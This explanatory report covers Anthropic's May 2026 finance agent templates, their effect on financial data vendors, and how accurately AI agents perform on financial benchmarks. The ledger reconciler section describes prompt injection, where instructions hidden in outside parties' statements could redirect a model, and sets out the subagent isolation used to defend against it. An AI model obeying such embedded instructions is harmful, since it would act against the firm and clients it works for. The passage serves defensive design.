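# Anthropic's ten finance agents and the fall in financial data shares, May 2026

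## What financial data companies sell, and what an AI agent is

On 5 May 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, released ten agent templates for banks, insurers and asset managers. These are ready-made AI agents for jobs such as drafting a client presentation or reviewing financial statements. Shares in FactSet, which sells financial data, fell by as much as 8.1% after the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026), and shares in Morningstar, S&P Global and Moody's fell as well. All four companies also supply data to Claude, according to Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*. Whether the agents might compete with these companies or be large new customers for them depends first on what the companies sell.

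### The layers of the business

A financial data company collects, cleans and sells information such as company accounts, prices, credit ratings and indices. Its customers are mostly other firms, which often buy several products in one package. Some parts of that package would be much harder for a newcomer to reproduce than others.

The most basic part is raw fact, such as last year's sales, the price of a trade or the name of a new finance director. Much of this is public, because listed companies must publish their accounts. The *Wholesale Data Market Study* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, explains that one person's use of a piece of data leaves it intact for the next, and that copying it costs almost nothing. The facts that aren't public are those that arise inside somebody's private system. A stock exchange has the price of a trade before anyone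 else because the trade took place on its computers, and it can charge for early access. David Schwimmer, who runs the London Stock Exchange Group, had this in mind when he said that AI "cannot replicate or replace our real-time data", a remark in a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in February 2026.

Cleaned and linked datasets let analysts compare raw facts about different companies. Two companies may define operating profit differently and end their financial years in different months, and one may have changed its name after a merger. A data company's staff and software extract the figures from filings, convert them to a common definition, correct errors and link each record to the right company, so a search for one firm brings up its accounts, shareholders and suppliers together. FactSet (2025) lists nine datasets that an AI system can query directly, including company accounts,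 analysts' consensus forecasts, ownership, mergers and supply chains.

A rival can build the same tables from the same public filings, but the cost of the labour, decades of stored history and customers' trust in the numbers have protected the incumbents. Language models lower the labour cost. In Statementdog's transcript of FactSet's July 2026 earnings call, chief executive Sanoke Viswanathan said that new AI tools had more than halved the time staff spend extracting data tables wherever FactSet had fully installed them. Such tools reduce FactSet's costs, and presumably would reduce a challenger's too.

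Financial data companies also sell the software in which analysts use the data. FactSet's main program, the Workstation, lets a user screen thousands of companies, draw charts and analyse a portfolio. Competitors can write similar software, so customers stay mostly because of what they have already built on the Workstation. Viswanathan spoke of millions of models and billions of formulas and data points in use every day. In the FCA's survey, about 60% of customers of the vendors that gather and resell market data saw a credible alternative to their present supplier, and about 40% had switched at least partly in five years, but about 70% called switching difficult or named an obstacle to it.

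Credit ratings and indices are the hardest financial data products to displace, though not mainly because they are hard to produce. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. An index tracks the value of a defined basket of assets. Anyone with a price feed can average 500 share prices, but a fund that has promised its investors the return of the S&P 500 has to license the S&P 500. When financial contracts are priced using a benchmark, each new user makes those contracts easier for the others to trade, and the market usually settles on one benchmark. The FCA found average operating margins of around 56% at established benchmark providers, compared with around 11% at challengers.

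Regulation also supports demand for ratings. Banks and other investors use them to calculate how much capital the rules require them to hold, and many investors will only buy a bond that at least two agencies have rated. British rules make the agencies publish individual ratings free of charge, but institutions still pay for the complete database. The data businesses attached to the three largest agencies (S&P, Moody's and Fitch) receive more than 99% of that revenue in Britain. Borrowers pay more to have their debt rated, about £300 million a year in Britain, compared with at most £90 million for the data feeds. An AI model can write an opinion about a bond, but it can't make a regulator accept that opinion. The FCA's financial figures cover 2017 to 2022, before agents of this kind were on sale, so they show how strong these positions were then but not how well they will last.

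The four companies sit differently across these layers:

- FactSet, founded in 1978 and based in Connecticut, sells mainly cleaned datasets and the software for using them. FactSet (2025) told shareholders that it had about 9,000 client firms with more than 237,000 users, and that most of its revenue came from subscriptions. It also runs CUSIP, the standard system of identification codes for North American securities.
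- S&P Global has the widest spread: credit ratings, the S&P 500 and other indices, oil prices, and Capital IQ, a data and software product that competes with FactSet's.
- Moody's sells credit ratings, and also records on more than 600 million public and private companies, which banks use to judge borrowers and check clients.
- Morningstar rates investment funds and owns PitchBook, a database of private companies and the investors behind them.

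### Three ways of charging

A second copy of a dataset costs almost nothing to supply, so data companies base the price on what the buyer will do with it. The FCA describes separate licences for showing data to people, feeding it into a computer system, calculating new data from it and passing it on. A bank may need several licences for the same data, and banks complain that they pay for it several times. An agent that pulls figures into a financial model looks more like a computer system than a person at a screen, so using one reopens the question of which licence a bank needs.

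Pricing models also differ in how the bill grows. A seat is a subscription that lets one named person use a product. An enterprise agreement covers the whole firm for a set term at an agreed price. Under consumption pricing, the customer pays for the amount of data or computing it uses.

Suppose a bank has 100 analysts, each of whom looks up 5,000 items a year. It could pay $10,000 a year per seat, $1 million a year under an enterprise agreement, or $2 per item. The total is $1 million a year in every case. The bank then gives its analysts AI agents and cuts the number of analysts to 80.

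| Contract | 100 analysts | 80 analysts, same use per head | 80 analysts whose agents triple the use per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Enterprise agreement, until it expires | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Consumption | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Consumption with a $900,000 minimum | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $2,400,000 |

If the data seller charges per seat, it loses a fifth of its revenue however much data the agents use. If it charges by consumption, it breaks even once each remaining analyst's use rises by a quarter, and gains beyond that, assuming the price per item stays the same. A bank facing a bill of $2.4 million would ask for a discount or cap the number of queries.

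FactSet has been moving away from charging by the seat. Viswanathan said in March 2026 that less than 20% of annual subscription value (ASV), the yearly revenue FactSet expects from current subscriptions, was directly exposed to seats, according to MarketBeat's *FactSet Research Systems Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*. He attributed this to minimum payments and to the bundling of seats into enterprise agreements, but both protect FactSet's revenue only until the contract ends. A bank that has cut its analysts by then will negotiate its renewal based on the smaller number. Many clients won't renew for some time, because most of the ASV that FactSet renewed between March and May 2026 went into enterprise agreements of three years or more, according to Statementdog's transcript. In the same call, Joshua Warren, the chief financial officer, described consumption-based revenue as still modest and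 said that FactSet tries to secure minimum commitments for it.

### From chatbot to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. AI companies measure this work in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, and count both those that go into the model and those that come out. The simplest kind of chatbot runs the model once per question. If someone asks about a company's profit margin, the model answers from what it learned in training or what the user pasted in. If neither includes last week's results, the answer will be out of date or wrong.

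An AI agent carries out tasks of many steps by using tools such as databases, spreadsheets and files. Anthropic defines it as a model that directs its own process and use of tools, whereas a conventional program follows a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it has finished or needs to check with a person. The software developer Simon Willison explains that the model only produces text, some of which is a request for an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next input.

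A connector is the tool that matters most to data sellers. It lets the model query a seller's systems, or the bank's own, within the user's existing access. Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* says that an analyst who cannot open a record in the source system cannot reach it through Claude either. The exception is a custom connector with a shared login, which gives everyone who uses it the same access as that login. This matters to companies that license data to named people.

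These connectors run on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for linking AI applications to tools and data. Aalto University's *The Model Context Protocol* explains that before there was a standard, each new link needed custom code on both sides. Four AI applications and ten data sellers would have needed 40 separate links. With a shared protocol, each of the 14 parties does the work once. FactSet's clients can therefore reach its data through OpenAI's, Google's and Microsoft's products as well as Anthropic's, which keeps FactSet from depending on any one AI company. A bank can also try a rival seller's data with much less engineering than before.

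### One query, and who earns from it

Suppose an analyst at a bank that subscribes to both FactSet and Claude wants to compare a tyre maker's operating margin with those of three competitors over five years.

1. The analyst types the request. Claude's software passes it to the model with a description of the available connectors. Anthropic meters the tokens going in.
2. The model produces a short structured request that names the dataset, the companies, the item and the years. Anthropic meters the tokens coming out.
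3. The connector sends this request to FactSet's server under the analyst's login. FactSet's system checks that the bank's contract covers the data and returns the figures. Under consumption pricing FactSet earns something from this query. Under an enterprise agreement the bank has already paid.
4. The figures go back to the model as more tokens. One competitor's financial year ends in March, so the model requests quarterly figures to line up the periods, and both companies' meters may run again.
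5. The model writes a table and a short comment, for which Anthropic counts the last of the tokens. The analyst checks the work before anyone relies on it.

The bank pays both companies, because a connector does not come with the data. Anthropic offered the connectors it added in May to "joint customers", meaning firms that subscribe to Claude and also to the data seller in question. (On some Claude plans a subscription fee covers part or all of the token use.)

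When the bank instead uses an AI product that the data company has built, it pays only the data company, which pays for the tokens. The Information's *AI Tokenomics Come For Wall Street* (2026) reports that Moody's customers bear the token costs when they use its data through Claude, ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, while Moody's includes those costs in the price of its own AI tools. A seller that charges a fixed price for such a tool takes on a risk it did not have with a database, because an agent may run up token costs by repeating queries or trying one dataset after another. Warren said that tokens "were not a line item that we really thought about in 2025". Customers do not know how much they will use either, and FactSet's executives said that they want flexible pricing for that reason.

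The agent can also fetch the tyre makers' published accounts and calculate the margins itself, in which case no data company earns anything. A long annual report runs to tens of thousands of tokens, while the same five figures from a clean dataset take up perhaps a hundred. Somebody must then check that the model found the right line and treated all four companies alike. The bank therefore weighs the price of a licence against the cost of tokens and checking. As tokens get cheaper and models make fewer mistakes, a licence for tidied-up public filings becomes harder to justify. This hardly affects companies that sell live exchange prices or the right to call a fund an S&P 500 fund.

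## The ten agents and how they work

An agent's written instructions partly determine whether it takes a company's profit margin from a paid dataset or calculates it from the published accounts. Anthropic has put the instructions for all ten finance agents in a public code repository. The repository's front page, Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2026), describes them as starting points that each firm should adjust to its own way of working.

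### What each agent takes in and produces

In its May announcement, Anthropic listed five agents under research and client coverage and five under finance and operations. The repository's guide to running them unattended, *managed agent cookbooks*, shows the format of the request that starts each agent.

| Agent | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch builder | A target company, a possible buyer and the reasoning behind the deal | A valuation workbook and a draft pitchbook |
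| Meeting preparer | A client and a meeting in the calendar | A briefing pack |
| Earnings reviewer | A company's filings and earnings-call transcript for one period | An updated financial model and a draft research note |
| Model builder | A company, a type of model and a set of assumptions | A working financial model in Excel |
| Market researcher | An industry or theme, and an angle on it | An overview, a table of comparables and a shortlist of ideas |
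| Valuation reviewer | Private fund managers' reports of what their holdings are worth | A check of those values and a draft report for the fund's investors |
| General ledger reconciler | A trading date, a list of asset classes and two sets of accounts | A list of mismatches with their likely causes |
| Month-end closer | A legal entity and a month | Draft accounting entries and a report on what changed |
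| Statement auditor | A batch of investor statements and the fund's own valuation records | A list of inconsistencies, before the statements go out |
| KYC screener | The documents a new client has supplied | A client file with gaps marked for the compliance team |

Some of these jobs are narrower than the announcement suggests. For example, Anthropic announced that its statement auditor reviews financial statements, but the version in the repository checks what a private fund sends to its investors. None of the ten agents handles underwriting or claims, although Anthropic sells to insurers as well as banks.

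The agents also differ in how much data they need from outside sellers. The pitch builder, earnings reviewer, model builder, market researcher and valuation reviewer all need the company accounts and market values that FactSet and S&P Global sell. The ledger reconciler, month-end closer and statement auditor work almost entirely from a firm's own books, so they pose no threat to data sellers and bring them little business. The KYC screener starts from the client's documents, but checking who owns a company may require records like those Moody's sells.

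### How a template is built

Each template combines skills, connectors and subagents with a system prompt, the instructions given to the model before any request. A skill covers one method, such as valuing a company from its comparables, and the model loads it only when a task needs it. The subagents are additional models that each handle one part of the job. The pitch builder has one subagent for research, one for the valuation model and one for the slides.

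Nearly all of this is plain text that a banker could open and read. Anthropic wrote the skills in Markdown, a simple format for documents, and added a few scripts to install and check the files. The repository took up 291 kilobytes on 8 May, less than most phone photographs. Its licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and sell copies, so the files give Anthropic little protection from rival AI companies or data companies, which could adapt the same instructions to another model.

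The most important lines for data companies are in the skill for comparables, which *comps-analysis* (2026) reproduces on skills.sh, a public directory of skills. Claude must first look for a connector to S&P, FactSet or Daloopa, another seller of company financials. If it finds one, it must use only that source. Otherwise it may use a Bloomberg terminal, company filings in the American regulator's EDGAR database or other institutional sources. Web search may never be the primary source, because the results can be outdated or wrong and leave no audit trail.

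As shipped, the agents send work to the data sellers. But the rule treats the three sellers as interchangeable, so a bank that pays for more than one might ask why it does. Anthropic also encourages firms to edit the files and swap the connectors, and putting free filings first would take a minute. The bank would then need the extra tokens and checking that raw filings require.

Anthropic supplied the core plugin with 11 connectors, including ones for FactSet, S&P Global, Moody's, Morningstar and PitchBook. S&P Global and the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) also contributed plugins. S&P's plugin uses Capital IQ data to produce company profiles, earnings previews and summaries of funding rounds, so it gives Claude users a reason to choose S&P's data over FactSet's.

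### Beside an analyst or unattended

A firm can run the same template in two ways. The first is as a plugin that works alongside an analyst in Claude Cowork or Claude Code. Cowork is a desktop application that reads and writes local files and uses connected services, while Claude Code is a tool that technical staff operate by typed commands. The analyst adds the plugin from a settings menu and makes a request in ordinary words or with a short command such as "/comps". The agent might return a spreadsheet of comparable companies, a PowerPoint draft and a covering note. The analyst can see the list of companies as the agent builds it and object to any that don't belong.

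The other way is to run the agent as a Claude Managed Agent. *Claude for the financial industry*, Anthropic's undated guide for firms adopting its products, describes this as a cloud service that Anthropic hosts. The bank's engineers run a script that uploads the skills, creates the subagents and sets up the main agent. The bank's software can then send the agent requests, on a nightly schedule or for a whole list of deals, and a session can last for hours. The engineers set permissions for each tool. A credential vault stores the logins the agent needs, and a log records every tool call and decision for compliance staff to inspect.

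This version was less mature at launch. Managed Agents were in public beta, and the feature that lets a main agent delegate to subagents was a research preview. Subagents could not call subagents of their own.

The agents' ability to run unattended probably matters more to data sellers than the plugin does, since a scheduled job can look up more companies overnight than an analyst does in a week. Scheduled jobs are also a poor fit for per-seat licences, because no particular person is using the data when a job runs on stored credentials.

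### The pitch builder, step by step

The pitch builder turns a company's name and a sentence about its situation into a valuation workbook and a slide deck. According to *Pitch Agent*, an unofficial Thai-language guide to the repository that quotes the pitch builder's system prompt, the agent first chooses five to eight comparable companies and five to ten past takeovers. It then writes an overview of the company and fetches the figures through the connector to S&P's Capital IQ, and FactSet is not its default source.

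Suppose a bank wants to advise the board of a company that makes industrial valves. The company has EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) of $50 million, net debt of $80 million and 20 million shares. The agent values it by four methods:

1. **Comparables.** Five similar companies are worth 8, 9, 10, 11 and 13 times their EBITDA, counting both shares and debt. The middle multiple, 10, makes the valve maker worth $500 million. After subtracting the debt, $420 million remains for shareholders, or $21 a share.
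2. **Past takeovers.** Buyers of five similar companies paid 10, 11, 12, 12.5 and 14 times EBITDA, which is more than the stock market multiples because buyers usually pay extra for control. The middle figure gives $26 a share.
3. **Discounted cash flow.** This method adds up the cash the company should generate in future, marked down because later money is worth less. If it generates $30 million next year, growing by 3% a year for ever, and investors require a return of 9%, the business is worth 30 ÷ (0.09 − 0.03) = $500 million, again $21 a share. A real model would forecast several years separately before assuming steady growth.
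4. **Leveraged buyout.** This shows what a private equity firm could pay if it borrowed much of the price. Suppose the firm borrows $250 million and after five years sells the company for $638 million, with $150 million of debt left. It then keeps $488 million. To earn 20% a year on its own money it can put in only $196 million at the start, so it can pay $446 million in total, or about $18.30 a share.

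The agent gathers the results into a chart of ranges, which bankers call a football field. With required returns of 8% to 10% for the discounted cash flow and 15% to 25% for the buyout, the ranges are:

| Method | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparables | $16.00 | $21.00 | $28.50 |
| Past takeovers | $21.00 | $26.00 | $31.00 |
| Discounted cash flow | $17.40 | $21.00 | $26.00 |
| Leveraged buyout | $16.50 | $18.30 | $20.60 |

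The agent then fills in the bank's PowerPoint template and checks that totals agree, footnotes are in place and dates are consistent. Every result in the workbook must be a live formula that a reader can trace back to an input, and the agent must mark any number without a source as unsourced. It must stop for a banker's approval after the workbook and again after the slides.

The traceable formulas make arithmetic errors easier to catch, but a bad input can still go unnoticed. If the agent used the wrong year's profit for the middle comparable and got a multiple of 11 instead of 10, the central value would rise from $21 to $23.50 a share, and every formula would still be correct. The choice of comparables matters as much. Without the company valued at 13 times EBITDA, the top of the first range would fall from $28.50 to $23.50. A banker needs some knowledge of valves to judge whether that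 company belongs in the set.

### The ledger reconciler, step by step

The general ledger is a firm's master set of accounts, and a subledger holds the detail behind one part of it, such as each trade a fund has made. The two should agree, and accountants call a mismatch a break. Finding its cause can mean searching several systems. The reconciler does this for a chosen trading date and set of assets.

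The agent first puts both sets of records into the same format, so that dates, amounts and identifiers are directly comparable. It then pairs the lines and sorts them by whether they match, as the copy of the skill in Claude Marketplaces' *Gl Recon* explains. By default it accepts a difference of 0.01 in an amount and none in a quantity. Take a fund that keeps its accounts in dollars and checks four positions for 5 May:

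| Position | General ledger | Subledger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares in company A | $50,000 | $50,000 | Match |
| A bond worth €1 million | $1,100,000 | $1,101,200 | Amount break of $1,200 |
| 5,000 shares in company B | $200,000, posted 6 May | $200,000, posted 5 May | Timing break |
| Shares in company C | 2,000 shares, $80,000 | 4,000 shares, $160,000 | Quantity break of 2,000 shares |

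The agent gives each break a likely cause, which the skill treats as a hypothesis. For the bond, the euro amounts match but the dollar amounts don't, so the exchange rate is the likely cause. The agent sorts the breaks by dollar size, which puts company C first.

To trace a cause, the agent fetches the accounting entry behind the ledger line and the trade behind the subledger line and compares their details. skills.sh's *break-trace* (2026) gives the steps. For company C, the agent finds two trades in the subledger that are identical except for their reference numbers, so somebody has recorded one purchase twice. For the bond, the ledger used a rate of 1.1000 dollars to the euro and the subledger used 1.1012, from a different exchange-rate supplier. The dates for company B differ because the ledger records a trade when it settles, a day after the trade, so nothing needs correcting.

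Each finding goes into the report as one sentence with a responsible department, an expected date for the break to clear and a recommended action. Tessl's *break trace*, another directory's copy of the skill, lists the possible actions as monitor, adjust, raise a ticket or suppress. *GL Reconciler*, another page of the Thai guide, quotes the agent's system prompt, which includes "unknown" among the causes the agent can give.

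Three subagents divide the work, mainly for security. A fund's records include statements from outside banks and trading partners, and a language model may obey an instruction hidden in a document as if its user had given it. According to Anthropic's notes on the agent, also titled *GL Reconciler*, only one subagent, the reader, can therefore open outsiders' files. The reader can search and read them but has no connectors and can't write anything, and it must return its findings in a fixed format of limited length. A second subagent, the critic, rechecks each break against trusted records. The resolver, which never opens an outsider's file, then writes the report for the financial controller to sign.

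This should stop a malicious statement from reaching the fund's systems. A false figure in the right format could still get through the reader, so the critic's check matters too. The files are less consistent about the subledger. The matching skill treats subledger extracts as untrusted, but the main agent queries the subledger directly, although according to the notes it touches no untrusted documents. A fund that gets its subledger from an outside administrator would want to settle whether to treat it as trusted before running the agent.

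### Human sign-off and unattended running

Anthropic says on the repository's front page that all ten agents draft models, memos, research notes and reconciliations for a qualified professional to review. They do not recommend investments, execute transactions, commit an insurer to a risk, post to a ledger or approve a new client, and a person must sign off on every output. The firm using them remains responsible for checking the work and obeying the law.

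The agents can still run unattended. The reconciler, for example, can work overnight and leave a report for the controller without doing anything irreversible. The main safeguard is that the agents lack the tools to do more. The reconciler's connections to the ledger and subledger are read-only, and the pitch builder can't send email or messages. Without a tool for posting entries, a model can't post one even if it fails to follow an instruction not to.

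However, a firm can remove that safeguard by adding a connector that writes to its ledger, and the licence lets it change the files freely. The month-end closer has a subagent called "poster", and the valuation reviewer has one called "publisher". These names suggest a wider role, but under the stated limits the subagents presumably prepare entries and reports for approval.

Agents can also pass work to each other before a person has looked at it. The reconciler can request that its breaks go to the month-end closer once the critic, another model, has checked them. A script confirms that the receiving agent is on an approved list and that the message has the right format, but it does not check the accounting. If the reconciler has misread the exchange rate, the closer may build a month's draft entries on the error. A person still sees the entries before anyone posts them, but by then has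 to search two agents' work for the mistake.

The pitch builder's two stops cause a similar problem. In Cowork, a banker can review the workbook and tell the agent to continue. In an overnight run, the agent either waits until morning or, if the firm has removed the stop, builds slides on a valuation nobody has checked.

Sign-off also takes time. If a fund has 10,000 lines a night and 99% of them match, the controller has 100 explanations to check, which takes five hours at three minutes each. A busy controller will be tempted to approve them in bulk. Anthropic's sales message points towards less supervision. Ni (2026) reports in *'Stop prompting, start delegating': Anthropic exec to banks* that the company's head of banking told a conference in New York that the future lay in agents working autonomously alongside employees.

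### What was new on 5 May

Much of the May release already existed in some form. By August 2025, Anthropic's finance page, *Transform financial services with Claude*, offered financial modelling, comparisons with peer companies, and pitch decks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Updates for Finance* reported that Anthropic expanded the product in 2025 with an Excel add-in, more data connectors, and ready-made skills.

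At first Anthropic limited those skills to customers who joined a waiting list. Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services Skills* describes one that built tables of comparables from FactSet, Capital IQ or Zacks data and returned a spreadsheet, slides and a written explanation. Another produced discounted cash flow models. The earnings skill wrote 8- to 12-page reports on a company's quarterly results, according to Anthropic's *Six skills for financial service professionals*.

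The repository dates from 23 February 2026. *fsi comps analysis* (2026) shows that the skills.sh directory had recorded the repository's comparables skill by 25 February, under an earlier repository name that ended in "plugins". The directory first recorded the skill for tracing ledger breaks on 6 May, the day after the launch. Anthropic may have written the files before the directory recorded them, but the dates suggest that the research side came first and that much of the accounting side arrived in May.

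The pitch builder therefore mostly combined things Claude could already do. A banker could already ask Claude for comparables, a cash flow model and slides, but now one agent produced them all in order, with checks in between. Anthropic also released the files for running all ten agents as Managed Agents. It recommended using them with Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 64.37% on a benchmark of financial tasks.

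Claude could already connect to FactSet, S&P Capital IQ, Morningstar, PitchBook and LSEG, among others. Anthropic added eight more connectors on 5 May:

- Fiscal AI, for the accounts of listed companies.
- Financial Modeling Prep, for share prices, company accounts, filings and transcripts.
- Dun & Bradstreet, for verified business identities.
- IBISWorld, for revenue, costs and forecasts by industry.
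- Guidepoint, for more than 100,000 transcripts of interviews with industry experts.
- Third Bridge, also for expert interviews.
- SS&C Intralinks, for the confidential documents that buyers examine before a deal.
- Verisk, for insurance data.

Fiscal AI and Financial Modeling Prep overlap most directly with FactSet's core business, and a FactSet customer could now try either inside Claude. But none of the eight was among the 11 connectors in the repository's core plugin on 8 May, so a firm had to add them itself.

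Moody's launched an app rather than a plain connector to offer its credit ratings and company records. A connector returns data for Claude to present, whereas an app built on MCP displays the seller's own interactive tools inside Claude, giving the seller more control over what the customer sees.

Anthropic also promoted its add-ins for Microsoft 365. Claude builds models and checks formulas in Excel, drafts PowerPoint slides that update when the numbers change, and edits credit memos in Word to fit a firm's template. It carries what it knows about the task between programs, so the analyst doesn't have to explain the model again when making the slides. The Excel, PowerPoint and Word add-ins were generally available at launch. The Outlook add-in, which sorts email, arranges meetings and drafts replies, was still "coming soon", although Anthropic's deployment guide lists it with the others.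 These add-ins may matter to FactSet as much as the agents do, because they put Claude in the programs where analysts use FactSet's data.

### What has changed since May

The templates have kept changing. Claude Marketplaces lists the ledger-matching skill as last updated on 21 August, with about 1,300 installations, compared with 3,400 for earnings analysis and 2,300 for comparables. The figures don't show how many banks use the skills, but they suggest more interest in the research tools, which need purchased data, than in the accounting ones. Newer models are also available, and customers quoted in Anthropic's *Claude for financial services* now praise Claude Fable 5 for financial work.

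The main addition was Claude for Financial Advisors, which Anthropic launched on 14 September for people who manage the money of individuals and families. It helps them prepare for client meetings, review portfolios and handle follow-up, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets financial advisers with new Claude tool*. It connects Claude to software and data from companies including BlackRock, Charles Schwab, Addepar, Envestnet and Orion. Days earlier, OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for investment bankers and equity researchers, with tools for research, modelling and client materials.

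## How accurately AI agents do financial work

In its May announcement, Anthropic reported one measure of accuracy, a score of 64.37% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the Finance Agent benchmark. Anthropic recommended this model for the ten agents. Vals AI, a start-up that tests AI models, created the benchmark and ran it with its own tools rather than Anthropic's templates, so the score is only indirect evidence of the agents' accuracy.

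### What the 64% measures

Finance experts recruited for *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) wrote its 537 questions. They had at least two or three years' experience at firms such as Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan. Each expert supplied a question, its answer, the steps to reach it and the documents needed, and a second expert checked the calculation.

Just over half of the questions are easy, such as finding Salesforce's revenue for one quarter. Harder ones include working out an insurer's adjusted profit and estimating how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions if it borrowed up to twice its EBITDA. Models did best at looking up facts and worse at financial modelling and market analysis.

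The model has four tools: a web search, a search of the EDGAR database of company filings, a tool that saves the text of a web page, and one that queries the saved text. None of them gives access to a paid dataset, so the benchmark tests agents that read free filings and do the calculations themselves, which earns data companies nothing.

One example question in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, the version that Anthropic quoted, is how Netflix's share buybacks changed between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024. The model must find two annual reports, locate the buyback table in each and add up three months of purchases. The total fell from 5,477,608 shares to 1,165,827, a drop of 79%.

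A separate AI model grades the answers against a list of checks. For a question about the car dealer Carvana's gross profit per vehicle, the list has two dollar amounts, a growth rate and two reasons for the growth. Another check is for anything that contradicts the expert's answer. In version 1.1, GPT-5.2 grades each answer three times, and the most common verdict counts.

Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) warn that unvalidated AI judges of investment reasoning may reward long or confident answers. The risk is lower when the judge is checking for a particular number. But the sample answer on Netflix also attributed the fall in buybacks to a higher share price, and the expert's answer gives no reason for the fall, so an answer can pass with an explanation that nobody has verified.

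The best model in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, scored 46.8%, so Opus 4.7's result was a large improvement in about a year, although Vals AI had cleaned up the questions in between. Opus 4.7 led the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by only about one percentage point, or three or four of the 337 questions in the private test set.

### A harder version, a week later

On 12 May, a week after Anthropic's announcement, Vals AI released a second version of the test. Opus 4.7 scored 51.51% on it.

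Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* has 927 questions set at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. They draw on more documents and allow less rounding than those in the previous version. An answer that fails any check marked as a "dealbreaker" scores zero, regardless of the rest. Three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, judge the answers. Each model under test takes the whole test three times, with tools that include a calculator and a share price lookup.

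A model can get a financial question wrong by using the wrong figure from a company's accounts. One sample question is whether the insurer Centene owed rebates for 2020 or 2025. American health insurers must pay rebates if they spend less than 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan. In 2020 Centene spent $86.3 billion on care and took in $100.1 billion of premiums, a ratio of 86.2%, so on a company-wide basis it owed nothing. If the model divides by premium and service revenue together, $103.8 billion, the ratio is 83.1% and Centene seems to have missed the 85% minimum.

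By late October the best scores varied greatly by type of question:

| Type of question | Best score by any model | Closest of the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | 84.8% | Earnings reviewer |
| Market analysis | 79.7% | Market researcher |
| Adjustments to reported profit | 60.5% | Model builder |
| Comparables | 52.0% | Pitch builder |
| Past takeovers | 49.8% | Pitch builder |
| Financial modelling | 34.5% | Model builder |

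The pitch builder's main tasks are near the bottom for accuracy on Vals AI's benchmark. Comparables questions require the model to make several companies' figures comparable, often by adjusting for items in the footnotes, which is much of the work behind FactSet's and S&P Global's datasets. On this evidence, a bank that replaces its data subscription with an agent and free filings would get many wrong multiples. The benchmark does not test this directly by asking one model the same questions with and without a paid connector.

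Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the top overall score on version 2, at 65.40%, almost 14 points above Opus 4.7. When only perfect answers counted, the best result was 55.79%.

Vals AI revised the test again in October, releasing version 2.1 with new judges and some rewritten questions. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on this version with 69.47%, and it still led on 25 November, according to Vals AI's *Vals Index*. Some of the apparent progress comes from the revision. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.59% on version 2 and 67.85% on version 2.1, while Gemini 4 Argon gained only about two points. May's 64.37% and November's 69.47% are therefore not directly comparable.

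Cheap models also score almost as well. Meta's Muse Ember scored 63.83% on version 2.1, and its tokens cost one-eightieth as much as Fable 5.2's. Tokens are becoming a minor part of the cost of working from free filings, and the remaining cost is finding and fixing mistakes.

### Spreadsheets and deal work

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* tests work closer to what the model builder does. It has 103 tasks, 51 of them in the private test set, and each requires a complete financial model that would take an expert at least five hours to build. The agent does each task twice. First it fills in an empty template, and the score is the share of cells that match the expert's version. Then it builds the workbook from scratch, and an AI judge checks the numbers, formulas and presentation.

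Opus 4.7 scored 63.73%. Claude Fable 5.1 led in October with 76.67%, and each task took it about half an hour and cost $15.93. On the current version of the benchmark, which uses a different judge, Fable 5.2 leads with 77.38%.

Without a template, Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of those on numbers. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even if one of those cells holds the wrong figure. The pitch builder's requirement for live formulas therefore addresses the part of the work that the models already do better.

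Fable 5.1 did worst on discounted cash flow and leveraged buyout models, scoring about 70% on each. These are long chains of linked calculations, so an early mistake spreads through the workbook. Fable 5.1 scored 82% on tables of comparables, while the best model in Finance Agent v2 scored 52% on them. The Excel test is more lenient, because it gives partial credit and has no dealbreakers. Most of its tasks also come with clean data, whereas in Finance Agent the model has to find and adjust the figures, which probably explains some of the gap.

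Partial credit is a reasonable way to grade a draft that a banker will finish. Vals AI says high scores on the Excel test indicate substantial but incomplete work that isn't ready for a client.

Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tests and training data to AI developers, runs a broader test of professional work. *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced the test in January with 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. An agent has to find the information it needs in a project's files and use several applications. The best model completed 24.0% of the tasks on the first attempt.

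By June, Claude Fable 5 was completing 47.7% of the banking tasks, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* now lists Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 71.3%.

These figures aren't strictly comparable either. The first covers all three professions, and in September Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, revised the tasks and stopped rewarding noncommittal answers. Each model now attempts each of 240 tasks three times, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*. Still, changes in the test alone are unlikely to explain a rise from a quarter to almost three quarters in under a year.

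### Closing the books

The evidence on accounting is thinner and older. In summer 2025, Penrose Labs published AccountingBench, which tested models on a year of financial data from a real software company and compared their work with a human accountant's. The accounting firm GMA describes the results as mixed and points out that small errors in the books can compound. An error in January's closing balance carries into February's opening balance, so a model that does one month well may still do poorly over a full year.

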